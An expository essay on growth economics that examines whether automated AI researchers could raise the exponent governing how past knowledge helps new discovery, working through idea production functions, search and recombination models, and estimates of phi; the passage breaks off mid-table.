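# Whether automated researchers change how much past knowledge helps future research

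## What the knowledge-feedback exponent measures

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as production, with researchers' time and existing knowledge as inputs and new knowledge as the output. The knowledge-feedback exponent, φ (phi), measures the percentage change in the flow of new knowledge when the stock of existing knowledge rises by one percent and research effort stays the same. If φ is 0.5, starting with one percent more knowledge yields about half a percent more new knowledge each year. Most growth models treat φ as a constant that nobody can change, though economists can estimate it.

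Automated researchers give a reason to doubt that. No person can read more than a small fraction of published research, and AI systems can read far more. If human limits on finding and absorbing knowledge help keep φ low, AI researchers might raise it. They might instead multiply research output by some fixed factor and leave φ unchanged. Or the obstacle might be that good ideas are running out, in which case better reading won't help much. These possibilities lead to very different growth paths, as the algebra of one short equation shows.

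### The equation and its two exponents

The equation is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the knowledge stock, the amount of existing knowledge, which economists usually measure by the productivity it makes possible. dA/dt is the flow of new knowledge. L is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that scales the flow. The research-effort exponent λ is the percentage change in the flow when effort rises by one percent. The usual reason for putting λ below one, which Charles Jones gives in his survey of the field, *Growth and Ideas* (2005), is that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new knowledge by about 52 percent.

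Jones describes φ as a net figure. Past discoveries make new ones easier, an effect economists call standing on shoulders, because a chemist today starts with instruments, methods and results that a chemist in 1900 lacked. Past discoveries can also make new ones harder, an effect called fishing-out, because earlier researchers took the easiest ones. If the first effect multiplies the flow of discoveries by A^s and the second by A^(−f), their product is A^(s−f), so φ = s − f and only the difference shows up in the totals. A φ of 0.3 could come from a weak benefit and almost no depletion (0.4 − 0.1), or from a large benefit and severe depletion (2.0 − 1.7). The distinction hardly matters for a forecast as long as the people doing the research stay much the same, but it matters a lot once a new kind of researcher might change s without changing f.

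The table works out what different values of φ imply. The last column assumes that research effort never grows.

| φ | Flow of new knowledge when A doubles | Growth rate of A when A doubles | Path of A over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | unchanged | exponential |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | grows as the square of time |
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% | grows in a straight line |
| −2 | down 75% | down 88% | grows as the cube root of time |

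Paul Romer's 1990 model assumes φ = 1. Under this assumption, a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate, and a rising number makes growth speed up. But the number of researchers in the United States rose a great deal over the twentieth century while growth stayed near two percent a year. Jones argued in 1995 that φ must therefore be below one.

When φ is between 0 and 1, each discovery makes the next one easier, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate steady with a fixed workforce. When φ is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder on balance. People use the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" for both situations, which causes confusion. Jones (2022) distinguishes them in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explaining that proportional improvements get harder whenever φ is below 1, while improvements of a fixed size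 get harder only when φ is below 0. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, describe any φ below 1 as ideas becoming "fished-out". That description is too broad, because at φ = 0.5 the benefit of past knowledge still outweighs the depletion.

### Growth with human researchers

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

g = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

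For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate, for any φ below one:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant δ. A permanent doubling of δ, say from better laboratories, speeds growth up for a while, but the growth rate then settles back to where it was. Knowledge stays on a higher path, and at φ = 0.5 it ends up at four times the level it would otherwise have reached. Jones makes the same point about moving a larger share of workers into research. Economists call this a level effect. An exponent effect, a change in φ itself, alters the long-run growth rate and how research responds to every later addition to knowledge.

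For human researchers, n cannot stay above the population growth rate indefinitely, because the share of people who do research cannot pass 100 percent. With one percent population growth, the benchmark that Jones uses gives long-run growth in living standards of about 0.3 percent a year, compared with the two percent Americans are used to. On this account, most of the difference came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of workers and capital, all of which have limits.

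### Growth when AI does the research

AI researchers could break the link to population, because the supply of them depends on technology. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently software turns chips into research work. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable researchers. Research effort is proportional to knowledge, L = kA, and the idea production function becomes

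dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(λ+φ)

with a growth rate of δ k^λ A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above one, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. If the sum is below one, the growth rate falls. For φ below one, the same condition says that the returns parameter, r = λ/(1 − φ), is above one.

The growth formula for human researchers, g = rn, shows why this ratio matters. Each one percent of growth in research effort eventually produces r percent growth in knowledge. When AI does the research, r percent more knowledge means r percent more researchers, who then produce more knowledge. Each round of growth is larger than the last if r is above one and smaller if it is below.

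If λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.3, r is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and growth slows down. If φ rises to 0.5, r becomes 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and growth accelerates until knowledge in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. A 0.2 rise in φ, which would be hard to detect in most attempts to measure it, is therefore enough to switch the model from slowing growth to accelerating growth.

Close to the threshold, the growth rate changes slowly, even when it eventually becomes infinite. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 10 percent a year. With φ = 0.5, the growth rate takes 50 years to reach 20 percent and another 25 to reach 40 percent, and it becomes infinite after a century. With φ = 0.3, it takes a century to fall to 5 percent. An observer would have trouble distinguishing the two cases for the first couple of decades. A higher starting growth rate shortens all of these times in proportion, and values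 of r further above one shorten them too.

Jones derives a closely related condition from a model in which machines take over a share α of research tasks while people still produce the goods. Growth explodes once α reaches 1 − φ, so if 1 − φ is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research tasks is enough. Reaching the threshold without exceeding it is sufficient because the human workforce is also growing. Jones raises two doubts about this result. First, computers, lasers and the internet have long automated parts of research without visibly raising American growth, though growth might have fallen without them. Second, the explosion requires ideas of arbitrarily high productivity to exist. If there is a best possible idea, research in the model reaches it in finite time and knowledge then stops growing.

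Almeida and colleagues tried several ways of putting AI into the idea production function, including one where AI strengthens the standing-on-shoulders effect. In simulations calibrated on American data, they found that explosive growth requires very specific combinations of parameter values. The threshold exists, but whether AI could push an economy past it depends on the starting value of φ, which is harder to determine than it seems.

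### The unit of knowledge

The best-known estimate of φ for the whole American economy is −2.1, which Almeida and colleagues take from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Taken literally, it means that doubling the knowledge stock cuts the flow of new knowledge by more than three-quarters, which would suggest that fishing-out outweighs standing on shoulders.

But nobody observes knowledge directly. The −2.1 comes from treating productivity as the knowledge stock, and productivity is a consequence of knowledge. Let A stand for productivity and B for knowledge counted some other way, for instance as the number of distinct useful results, and suppose that A = B^γ. If γ is 1/3, it takes eight times as many results to double productivity. Substituting B^γ for A in the idea production function gives

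γ B^(γ−1) dB/dt = δ L^λ B^(γφ)

and dividing through by γ B^(γ−1) leaves

dB/dt = (δ/γ) L^λ B^(1−γ(1−φ))

So the exponent for B satisfies 1 − φ_B = γ(1 − φ_A). With φ_A = −2.1 and γ = 1/3, the right-hand side is 3.1/3, or about 1.03, and φ_B is about −0.03, so past knowledge neither helps nor hurts when the same history is counted in results. With γ = 1/4, φ_B is about +0.23, and past knowledge helps. A negative φ for productivity therefore doesn't prove fishing-out on its own. It could equally mean that researchers find new results as easily as ever but each one adds less to output.

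If φ is below one for A, it is also below one for B, so the finding that steady percentage growth takes ever more research effort does not depend on the unit. Neither does the acceleration condition, provided the same unit is used throughout. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, it grows only as B^γ, and rewriting the condition in terms of B again gives λ + φ_A > 1. It is a mistake to take φ from one unit and assume that AI effort is proportional to knowledge measured in another.

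A second problem is that, under steady growth, the data determine only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which equals g/n. The estimate of −2.1 assumes that λ = 1, as Jones notes of the nearly identical figure of −2. With λ = 0.6, the same data would give a φ of about −0.86. This ratio, r, is 0.32 in both cases, well below one, so for the economy as a whole r is better established than φ.

Researchers now dispute how much the unit matters in practice. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that productivity data can show ideas getting harder to find only if idea growth translates one-to-one into output growth. They linked Census records on American firms to patents from 1977 to 2021, and examined the link from research spending to patents separately from the link from patents to productivity growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research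 spending rose. The elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending also rose, from 0.26 to 0.48, meaning that a given percentage increase in spending went with a larger percentage increase in patents than before. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and that relationship did not weaken, while growth from other sources fell.

This is good evidence that the choice of unit can reverse the apparent trend. It is weaker evidence about ideas in general, because patents cover only some of them and a patent granted in 1980 may not be comparable to one granted in 2020. The stable link between patents and productivity is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that each patent is worth less than it used to be. Estimates based on other measures and models differ even more. Almeida and colleagues cite one by Klüppel and Knott (2023) that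 puts φ between 1.02 and 1.24, above the value of 1 that Romer assumed. Published values range from −2.1 to above 1, so it seems unwise to treat any one of them as the constant that governs discovery.

### What researchers can take in

The idea production function doesn't describe how researchers acquire existing knowledge. Its A^φ term includes the whole stock of knowledge, as if every researcher could freely access and use all of it. Two ideas from the economics of innovation cast doubt on this assumption for human researchers.

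Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize, take in and use knowledge that others have produced. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the idea in papers of 1989 and 1990. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), Aghion and Jaravel credit them with the new insight that a firm's own research both produces discoveries and builds its ability to learn from others' research. A firm that does no research may be unable to use a competitor's published result, even though it is free to read. Aghion and Jaravel apply the same reasoning to countries, where those with few skilled workers can fall further behind as the frontier advances, even though the knowledge they lack already exists elsewhere.

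The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a researcher must learn before contributing to a field. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, found in 2009 that inventors' age at first invention and the size of research teams both rise as knowledge accumulates. In the idea production function, this burden looks the same as fishing-out, because both make the flow of discoveries per researcher fall as A rises and so lower the measured φ. But a shortage of good ideas would slow any researcher, human or machine, whereas a long apprenticeship slows people because they start out knowing nothing and have limited years in which to learn.

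A φ estimated from the past hundred years describes research done by humans, with human reading speeds and careers. How well it applies to AI researchers depends on whether it reflects the ideas themselves, the people looking for them, or both.

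## The case that the exponent depends on how much researchers can absorb

If people can find and use only a shrinking share of what is known, researchers who kept up with the literature would get more from the same stock of knowledge, and their φ would be higher than the one economists measure.

Splitting φ into the benefit of past knowledge and the depletion of easy ideas, φ = s − f, makes this precise. Suppose each researcher can use only A^κ of the stock. The access exponent, κ (kappa), measures how fast usable knowledge grows as the whole stock grows. At κ = 1 the usable share stays constant, and below 1 it falls. If the benefit comes only from usable knowledge, while depletion depends on everything that anyone has already found, the flow of discoveries is proportional to (A^κ)^s × A^(−f), so

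φ = κs − f

If s = 1 and f = 0.2, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises φ from 0.3 to 0.5. With λ = 0.6 and AI doing all the research, that turns slowing growth into accelerating growth. The only change is that each researcher can use more of the existing stock of ideas.

The same formula shows when better access would achieve little. Suppose φ is −2.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, and that κ = 0.5 and s = 1. Depletion must then be severe, with f = 2.6, and raising κ to 1 only lifts φ to −1.6. So the case for an exponent effect holds only if access improves in a way that persists as knowledge grows, and if depletion isn't so strong that it outweighs the improvement.

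In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that the supply of candidate ideas soon stops being a constraint. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". This supports the view that the researcher matters as well as the stock of ideas. But processing an idea includes building and testing it, so reading faster removes only part of this limit.

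Predictions about automated researchers often emphasise reading. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list the ability to "absorb more knowledge" among the advantages of AI systems over people. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that automated researchers will be able to "read every single ML [machine learning] paper ever written", think through every experiment their laboratory has ever run, and learn from what their copies are doing.

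An intern at a leading AI company told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. Years of experiments had taught him which ideas were likely to work. Aschenbrenner suggests that an AI system that had absorbed the whole literature and every past experiment might make such predictions better than anyone. It could then speed up research by not wasting scarce computing power.

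Wide reading could plausibly help past knowledge make new research easier, but that doesn't establish that φ would rise. Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could use computing power at least ten times more effectively, which would multiply output. When he answers the objection that ideas get harder to find, he accepts the basic model behind it and relies mostly on the enormous increase in research effort. To argue that wide reading raises φ, one has to explain how its advantage would change as the literature grew.

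### Combining what a researcher can use

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) presents a model in which access to knowledge determines the exponent. It distinguishes AI tools that help researchers find relevant knowledge, such as a search engine for scientific papers, from tools that predict which combinations of knowledge will be valuable, such as a system that predicts which molecules could become drugs. The two kinds of tool affect growth very differently in the model.

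In Agrawal and colleagues' model, each researcher can use A^κ pieces of knowledge from a stock of A. (Their paper writes φ for κ, which is confusing because the two are equal only under a further assumption.) They assume that κ lies between 0 and 1, so the usable share falls as the stock grows. This is their version of the burden of knowledge. They count knowledge as accessible if a researcher already knows it or could look it up when necessary, so better digital archives and search tools would raise κ even if nobody's memory improved.

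The researcher looks for discoveries among combinations of these pieces. Any given piece can be in a combination or out of it, so the number of possible combinations is

Z = 2^(A^κ)

Ten pieces give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Most of them are worthless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones. A separate parameter, θ (theta), describes how combinations turn into discoveries:

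discoveries per researcher = β (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here β is a constant that scales the result. When Z is large, one percent more combinations gives about θ percent more discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues call θ the fishing-out and complexity parameter, and a lower value means researchers gain less from a larger set of combinations. θ depends on what nature allows, how well researchers can pick out promising combinations, and whether earlier discoveries happened to open up fruitful research.

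As θ approaches zero, the formula turns into β times the natural logarithm of Z, which equals β ln(2) A^κ. The logarithm cancels the combinatorial explosion. One more usable piece of knowledge still doubles the number of combinations, but each doubling now adds only a fixed amount to the flow of discoveries. Multiplying by L^λ for the number of researchers and the duplication among them gives

dA/dt = β ln(2) L^λ A^κ

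This is Jones's idea production function with φ = κ. Long-run growth with human researchers is therefore λn/(1 − κ), where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. The table uses λ = 0.5 and n = 1 percent.

| κ | Usable out of 1 million pieces | Usable out of 100 million pieces | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) | 1% |
| 0.8 | 63,000 (6.3%) | 2.5 million (2.5%) | 2.5% |
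| 0.9 | 251,000 (25%) | 16 million (16%) | 5% |
| 1 | 1 million (100%) | 100 million (100%) | keeps rising |

At κ = 1 the model has the φ of 1 that Romer assumed, which is why growth in the last row keeps rising. φ is 1 as long as the share of the stock that researchers can use stays constant as the stock grows. Even if that share were always one percent, usable knowledge would still grow in proportion to A.

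The consequences are larger when AI does the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to knowledge. With λ = 0.5, the returns parameter r is 1 at κ = 0.5, so the growth rate stays constant. At κ = 0.8, r is 2.5 and growth accelerates. In this model, any lasting improvement in access that raised κ above 0.5 would make growth accelerate in an automated research sector.

AI tools that do something other than improve access have weaker long-run effects. A tool that raises β has only a level effect. Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tools that predict which combinations will work. These tools raise θ and speed up discovery for a while, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the growing complexity of the search eventually overwhelms any such tool. In their model, search engines therefore have a permanent effect on growth, while drug-prediction systems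 have a temporary one. This surprising ranking follows from letting θ decline as knowledge grows while holding κ constant. Search tools might also become less effective as the literature expands, in which case κ would drift down and part of the gain would disappear.

In this model, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.8 also affects both how much knowledge each researcher can use today and how that amount grows in future. With a million pieces of knowledge, the immediate effect is to multiply what each researcher can use by 63. Taken literally, the model implies that an economy growing at 1 percent a year would jump to 63 percent and still be growing at about 10 percent fifty years later. Counting the same knowledge as 10,000 larger pieces would reduce the initial jump to a factor of 16 but leave the long-run rate at 2.5 percent. A real search tool might provide the immediate gain without the lasting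 one, for example by letting every researcher use ten times as much knowledge at every date while κ stayed at 0.5.

### What happens to the combinations

The result that φ equals κ depends heavily on θ going to zero. Agrawal and colleagues show that if θ settles at any positive value, the growth rate eventually rises without limit, even with a fixed number of researchers.

Even a very small θ can push φ above 1. If κ = 0.5 and θ = 0.001, one percent more combinations yields only about a thousandth of a percent more discoveries. Yet φ rises from about 0.69 at a million pieces of knowledge to 0.92 at four million, passes 1 a little above five million, and is about 3.5 at a hundred million. It keeps rising because every addition to usable knowledge multiplies the number of combinations, and a positive θ means that some of this rapid growth carries over to discoveries.

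Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ goes to zero partly to keep growth from rising without limit, which they argue would break any reasonable growth model and disrupt any actual economy. Avoiding an implausible result is a fair reason to make an assumption, but it isn't evidence about how discovery works.

The assumption also has to be stronger than it looks, because φ settles at κ only if θ falls at least as fast as usable knowledge rises. In the example, a hundredfold increase in A increases usable knowledge tenfold, so θ has to drop to a tenth of its starting value or less. If θ only halves, φ at the larger stock is about 1.8 and growth still accelerates. Higher access makes usable knowledge grow faster, so the condition is harder to meet.

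If θ were slightly negative, which the paper rules out, discoveries per researcher would approach a ceiling as combinations multiplied, and φ would go to zero however much researchers could read. So φ = κ is a boundary case. It requires the difficulty of finding good combinations to cancel the combinatorial explosion almost exactly, so that each new piece of usable knowledge always adds the same number of discoveries.

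This explains why fishing-out disappears from the long-run exponent. In terms of φ = κs − f, the limiting model sets s to 1 and f to 0. Depletion affects how quickly θ declines, and so the path to the long run, but it has no further effect once θ has vanished. The model therefore can't produce a negative φ in its own unit of knowledge. It fits the −2.1 estimate only if productivity rises much more slowly than the number of discoveries. If doubling productivity takes sixteen times as many discoveries, an exponent of −2.1 for productivity corresponds to a κ of about 0.23. Raising κ to 0.8 would then raise the productivity exponent to 0.2. That is a very large improvement, but it relies on a conversion rate that nobody has observed directly.

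In the paper, teamwork leaves the long-run exponent at κ, even though a team can use more knowledge than one person can absorb. A team of m people whose knowledge doesn't overlap can use mA^κ pieces of knowledge. While θ is positive, merging two equal teams more than doubles what one of them would discover, because their pooled knowledge contains so many new combinations. Once θ reaches zero, the merged team discovers exactly twice as much as one of the original teams, so merging gains nothing.

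Overlap in what team members know further reduces the value of pooling their knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues include an extreme case in which all team members know the same things, so the team searches no better than one person. Copies of an AI system with identical training would start out close to this extreme. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to share what they learn, which would help most when different copies had learned different things.

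Other models suggest that better tools for combining ideas may not always speed up discovery. In the simulations in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI gets steadily better at combining ideas as it automates more of the research process. Researchers at first combine more distant ideas, but when AI performs more than about 80 percent of research, they shift back towards combinations closer to what they already know. With other parameter values, further automation eventually slows the growth of knowledge. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, add that AI may lighten the burden of knowledge while filtering out information that later proves valuable. A model in which better tools simply raise κ leaves out both possibilities.

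Agrawal, McHale and Oettl themselves used a different equation when they returned to the subject in *AI in Science* (2025):

dA/dt = ω A S

S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity, which combines their skill at generating questions, ideas and experimental designs with their skill at testing the results. AI raises ω, while the exponent φ is assumed to be 1. Doubling ω then permanently doubles the growth rate without changing φ. The paper still describes AI literature tools as a way of managing the burden of knowledge, so access still matters in its account. But it acknowledges that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates in models of combinatorial search", and it considers only changes in a steady growth rate to keep the analysis disciplined. It would consider a rise from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational.

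### Knowledge that people cannot process

AI could improve access to past knowledge by helping people with knowledge they can already understand, or by using knowledge that people can't handle at all. Bao, Yang and colleagues model this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth*, a poster for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. They call the first effect the intensive margin and the second the extensive margin. Their example of the extensive margin is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new materials, which they say would have taken people about 800 years.

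Let h be the share of existing knowledge that people can process, L the amount of research labour, and F the contribution of AI. F equals 1 without AI and rises towards a fixed ceiling as society spends more on the technology. In this notation, their equation is

dA/dt = δ [F h A L + (F − 1)(1 − h) A]

The first term is the work people do, with AI making them more productive. The second is the work AI does, with almost no human labour, on the knowledge people can't process. Suppose people can process a tenth of existing knowledge, and set L to 1. Without AI, the bracket equals 0.1A. If F rises to 2, people's contribution doubles to 0.2A and AI adds 0.9A from the knowledge they couldn't use, for a total of 1.1A. Discovery becomes eleven times as fast, and more than four-fifths of the new total comes from the extensive margin.

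This is weaker support for an exponent effect than it looks, because φ is 1 in the model both before and after AI arrives. Bao and colleagues hold h constant, so people can use the same share of knowledge however much there is, and doubling A always doubles the flow of discoveries. AI raises growth by a bounded factor, and the increase is permanent only because φ was already 1, the value that Jones rejected.

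This distinction, combined with the access exponent, gives a better argument for a change in φ. Suppose people can process A^κ pieces of knowledge, so h falls as the stock grows. Research by people alone then has φ = κ. If AI can use all the rest, its contribution is proportional to A − A^κ, which grows almost in proportion to A when the stock is large. At κ = 0.5 and a million pieces, people can use 1,000 and AI can use the other 999,000. The exponent for research as a whole then moves from 0.5 towards 1.

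That argument assumes that a piece of knowledge only AI can process is as productive as one that people understand. People concentrate on the parts of the literature they expect to be most useful, so the pieces they leave aside could be worth much less on average. If that average value also declined as the literature grew, the combined exponent would stay below 1. The equation also doesn't describe how a growing population of AI researchers would add to discovery, because the second term needs almost no human labour and F has a ceiling.

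### An exponent that moves with AI

Almeida and colleagues make φ itself depend on the amount of AI knowledge. In another of their models, φ is fixed at −2.1 for general knowledge and 0.6 for AI knowledge. AI knowledge makes researchers in the rest of the economy more productive, and general knowledge does the same for AI researchers. If the number of human researchers grows at 1 percent a year, general knowledge grows at 1.6 percent a year in the long run and AI knowledge at 5.2 percent. If the number of researchers shrinks at 1 percent a year, the long-run rates are −1.6 and −5.2 percent. AI amplifies the effect of population growth in this model but doesn't replace it, so they let φ vary to look for a way that growth could continue without a growing population.

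In the model with a moving exponent, AI helps researchers summarise, organise and combine what is already known. The equation for general knowledge, with A_G as its stock and A_AI as the stock of AI knowledge, is

dA_G/dt = δ L^λ A_G^φ, where φ = ln(c + A_AI/A_G)

In the model, past discoveries contribute more to new ones as AI knowledge grows relative to general knowledge. The starting stocks, 0.81 for AI and 32.1 for general knowledge, come from research on innovation by European firms and give a starting ratio of about 0.025. The paper describes c as an arbitrary constant and sets it to zero when analysing how the model behaves. The table shows how much the results depend on c.

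| c | φ at the starting ratio | φ when the two stocks are equal | Ratio at which φ reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.68 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.08 | 0.10 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

At c = 0.1, the starting exponent almost matches the estimate from American productivity data. At c = 2, the same economy starts with strong benefits from past knowledge and passes φ = 1 before the stock of AI knowledge is as large as the rest. At c = 1, the AI stock must grow about 68-fold relative to general knowledge before φ reaches 1. If it grew ten percentage points a year faster than general knowledge, this would take about 42 years.

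The logarithm is also a choice. The formula φ = ratio/(1 + ratio) starts at 0.02 too, and it also rises as AI grows relative to past knowledge. But it gives only 0.5 when the stocks are equal and never reaches 1, so the choice of formula determines whether AI could ever lift the exponent past the value at which growth speeds up.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI on its own doesn't produce lasting explosive growth in this model. Growth can overshoot briefly while AI knowledge expands rapidly, but it then falls back and follows population growth. As AI knowledge outgrows general knowledge, the exponent φ rises and general knowledge grows faster, which stops the ratio between the two stocks from rising further. In the long run, both stocks grow at the same rate and φ stops changing.

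The equations also determine where the exponent for general knowledge settles. In the simulation, AI research has a fixed φ of 0.86, and λ is 0.1 in both sectors. For both stocks to grow at the same steady rate, φ for general knowledge must also end up at 0.86. The constant c affects how much AI knowledge it takes to reach that value, but not the value itself. With c = 1, φ for general knowledge would rise from 0.02 to 0.86, and its long-run growth rate would be about seven times higher than if the ratio had stayed where it started. So AI has a large exponent effect in this model even though the explosion doesn't last.

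The growth rates deserve less confidence. With the research workforce growing at 1 percent a year, the paper's equations give long-run growth of 0.1 × 1 percent / 0.14, or about 0.7 percent. The paper reports a long-run rate that starts near 15 percent, which its equations don't seem to support, and later turns negative as the population shrinks.

More importantly, human researchers produce all the AI knowledge in this model. A larger AI stock makes past discoveries more useful, but it never adds researchers to either sector. The model therefore lacks the feedback loop that makes a modest rise in φ matter so much when AI does the research. Its conclusion that growth doesn't explode applies to AI that helps people read and combine ideas, and much less to automated researchers.

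None of these models estimates from data how AI changes φ. Agrawal and colleagues give examples of search and discovery tools and show what would follow if the tools raised κ. Almeida and colleagues take several parameters from earlier studies, but they assume the function that links AI to φ and list estimating it as future work. Estimating the effect would require following researchers with and without AI as knowledge accumulated, to see whether the gap in their output widened. Comparing the two groups at a single date wouldn't be enough, because a higher exponent and a one-time multiplication of output could produce the same gap.

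## The case that the exponent is fixed by the supply of ideas

The opposing view is that φ describes the ideas and has little to do with who is looking for them. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and those that remain would be just as hard for someone who had read every paper ever written. Some kinds of progress also have absolute limits. For example, a lamp that turns half its electricity into light can never become more than twice as efficient. On this view, AI researchers would get through the remaining ideas faster, but each advance would make the next one harder by as much as it does now.

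In some fields the order of discovery is easy to see. Arbesman, in *Quantifying the ease of scientific discovery*, measured how quickly new mammal species, minor planets and chemical elements became harder to find. *Eurekometrics* explains that the measurement used the size of each item as a crude proxy for difficulty. Astronomers find large asteroids before small ones, and reading more astronomy doesn't make the small ones brighter. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* quotes a 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion and others, who wrote that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen, "but it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

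The economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon blame this low-hanging-fruit effect for slower growth. By Gordon's figures, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, American productivity grew 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.40 percent a year between 2004 and 2014. A growing burden of knowledge could also cause such a slowdown, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the supply of ideas is responsible. The stronger argument comes from search theory, which derives φ from the supply of ideas alone.

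### Keeping the best of many draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) treats research as repeated sampling. Each new idea is a production technique whose quality is drawn at random from a probability distribution, and producers use the best technique found so far. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) sets out a simpler version, in which the distribution of undiscovered techniques stays the same whatever researchers have already learned.

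Suppose the distribution has a Pareto tail, which means that the chance of a random idea having productivity above x is x^(−α). A higher α makes exceptional ideas rarer. After N draws, the best idea is typically near the level that only one draw in N exceeds. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/N gives the productivity of the best idea:

A = N^(1/α)

If every researcher makes one draw per period, N grows by L each period. Differentiating, and then replacing N with A^α, gives

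dA/dt = (1/α) L N^(1/α − 1) = (1/α) L A^(1−α)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − α. The exponent φ depends only on the shape of the distribution, not on how much researchers have read or how quickly they work.

With α = 4, φ is −3. After 10,000 draws the best idea has a productivity of about 10, and reaching 20 takes 160,000 draws. The chance that the next draw beats the best so far falls by a factor of 16, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 160,000. But successful draws improve on the best by a third on average, whatever its level, so each success adds twice as much at 20 as at 10. Doubling productivity therefore cuts the flow of progress per researcher to an eighth, or 2⁻³, where the exponent is φ.

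A researcher who searches ten times faster makes ten times as many draws, and so has the same effect as ten ordinary researchers. If every researcher speeds up this much, progress is ten times as fast at first. The long-run growth rate doesn't change, but productivity ends up about 1.8 times (10^(1/4)) as high as it would have been.

With λ = 1, the returns parameter r is 1/α, so growth accelerates only if α is below 1. But a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 has no finite average, because extraordinarily good ideas are too common. Kortum assumes that α is above 1. Under that assumption, the model implies that AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips always face slowing growth, however good they are at the start.

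Estimates of α vary widely. The φ of −2.1 for the American economy corresponds to an α of 3.1. Kortum notes that econometric estimates of 1/α, the response of productivity to the stock of past research, are generally below 0.1. Estimates that low imply an α above 10 and a φ below −9. They also imply that industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth, so the two values of α may differ mainly because of how much growth is attributed to research.

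Lacking direct evidence about undiscovered techniques, Kortum inferred the Pareto shape from three trends: American research employment had grown rapidly, the number of patents had stayed roughly flat, and productivity had grown at a fairly steady rate. With any continuous distribution, the Nth draw has a 1/N chance of being the best so far, so a steadily growing research effort yields a constant number of record-breaking ideas each year. For those ideas to produce steady productivity growth, each must improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average, and only a Pareto distribution has that property.

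The patent trend has since changed. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, notes that if each patent still brought the same percentage improvement, the rise in all patents granted in the United States would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which hasn't happened. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise. But a text-based count of breakthrough patents, which should be less sensitive to the law, also grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones takes this as evidence that new ideas are numerous and small, and that very good ones are much rarer than a Pareto distribution implies.

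### Combinations from a thin-tailed distribution

If the chance of a random idea having productivity above x is e^(−x), an exponential distribution, the best of N draws grows roughly as ln N. Raising productivity from 10 to 20 then takes about 22,000 times as many draws, compared with 16 times in the Pareto example. If draws grew only in line with researchers' time, φ would be about −10 when productivity was 10 and about −20 when it was 20. This form of the fixed-supply view is even more pessimistic than Kortum's.

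Jones avoids this by treating ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. (His paper uses N for ingredients and K for recipes; here the letters are the other way round.) By the same count as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues, K ingredients give N = 2^K recipes. The best of them has a productivity of about

ln(2^K) = 0.69 K

Productivity therefore grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. Raising productivity from 10 to 20 still takes 22,000 times as many recipes, but increasing the number of ingredients from about 14 to about 29 provides them.

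This result depends on how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out. The table ignores constants and assumes that researchers evaluate every recipe.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Best of N draws grows as | Best of all recipes from K ingredients grows as | Productivity growth if K grows at a steady percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | N^(1/α) | 2^(K/α) | speeds up without limit |
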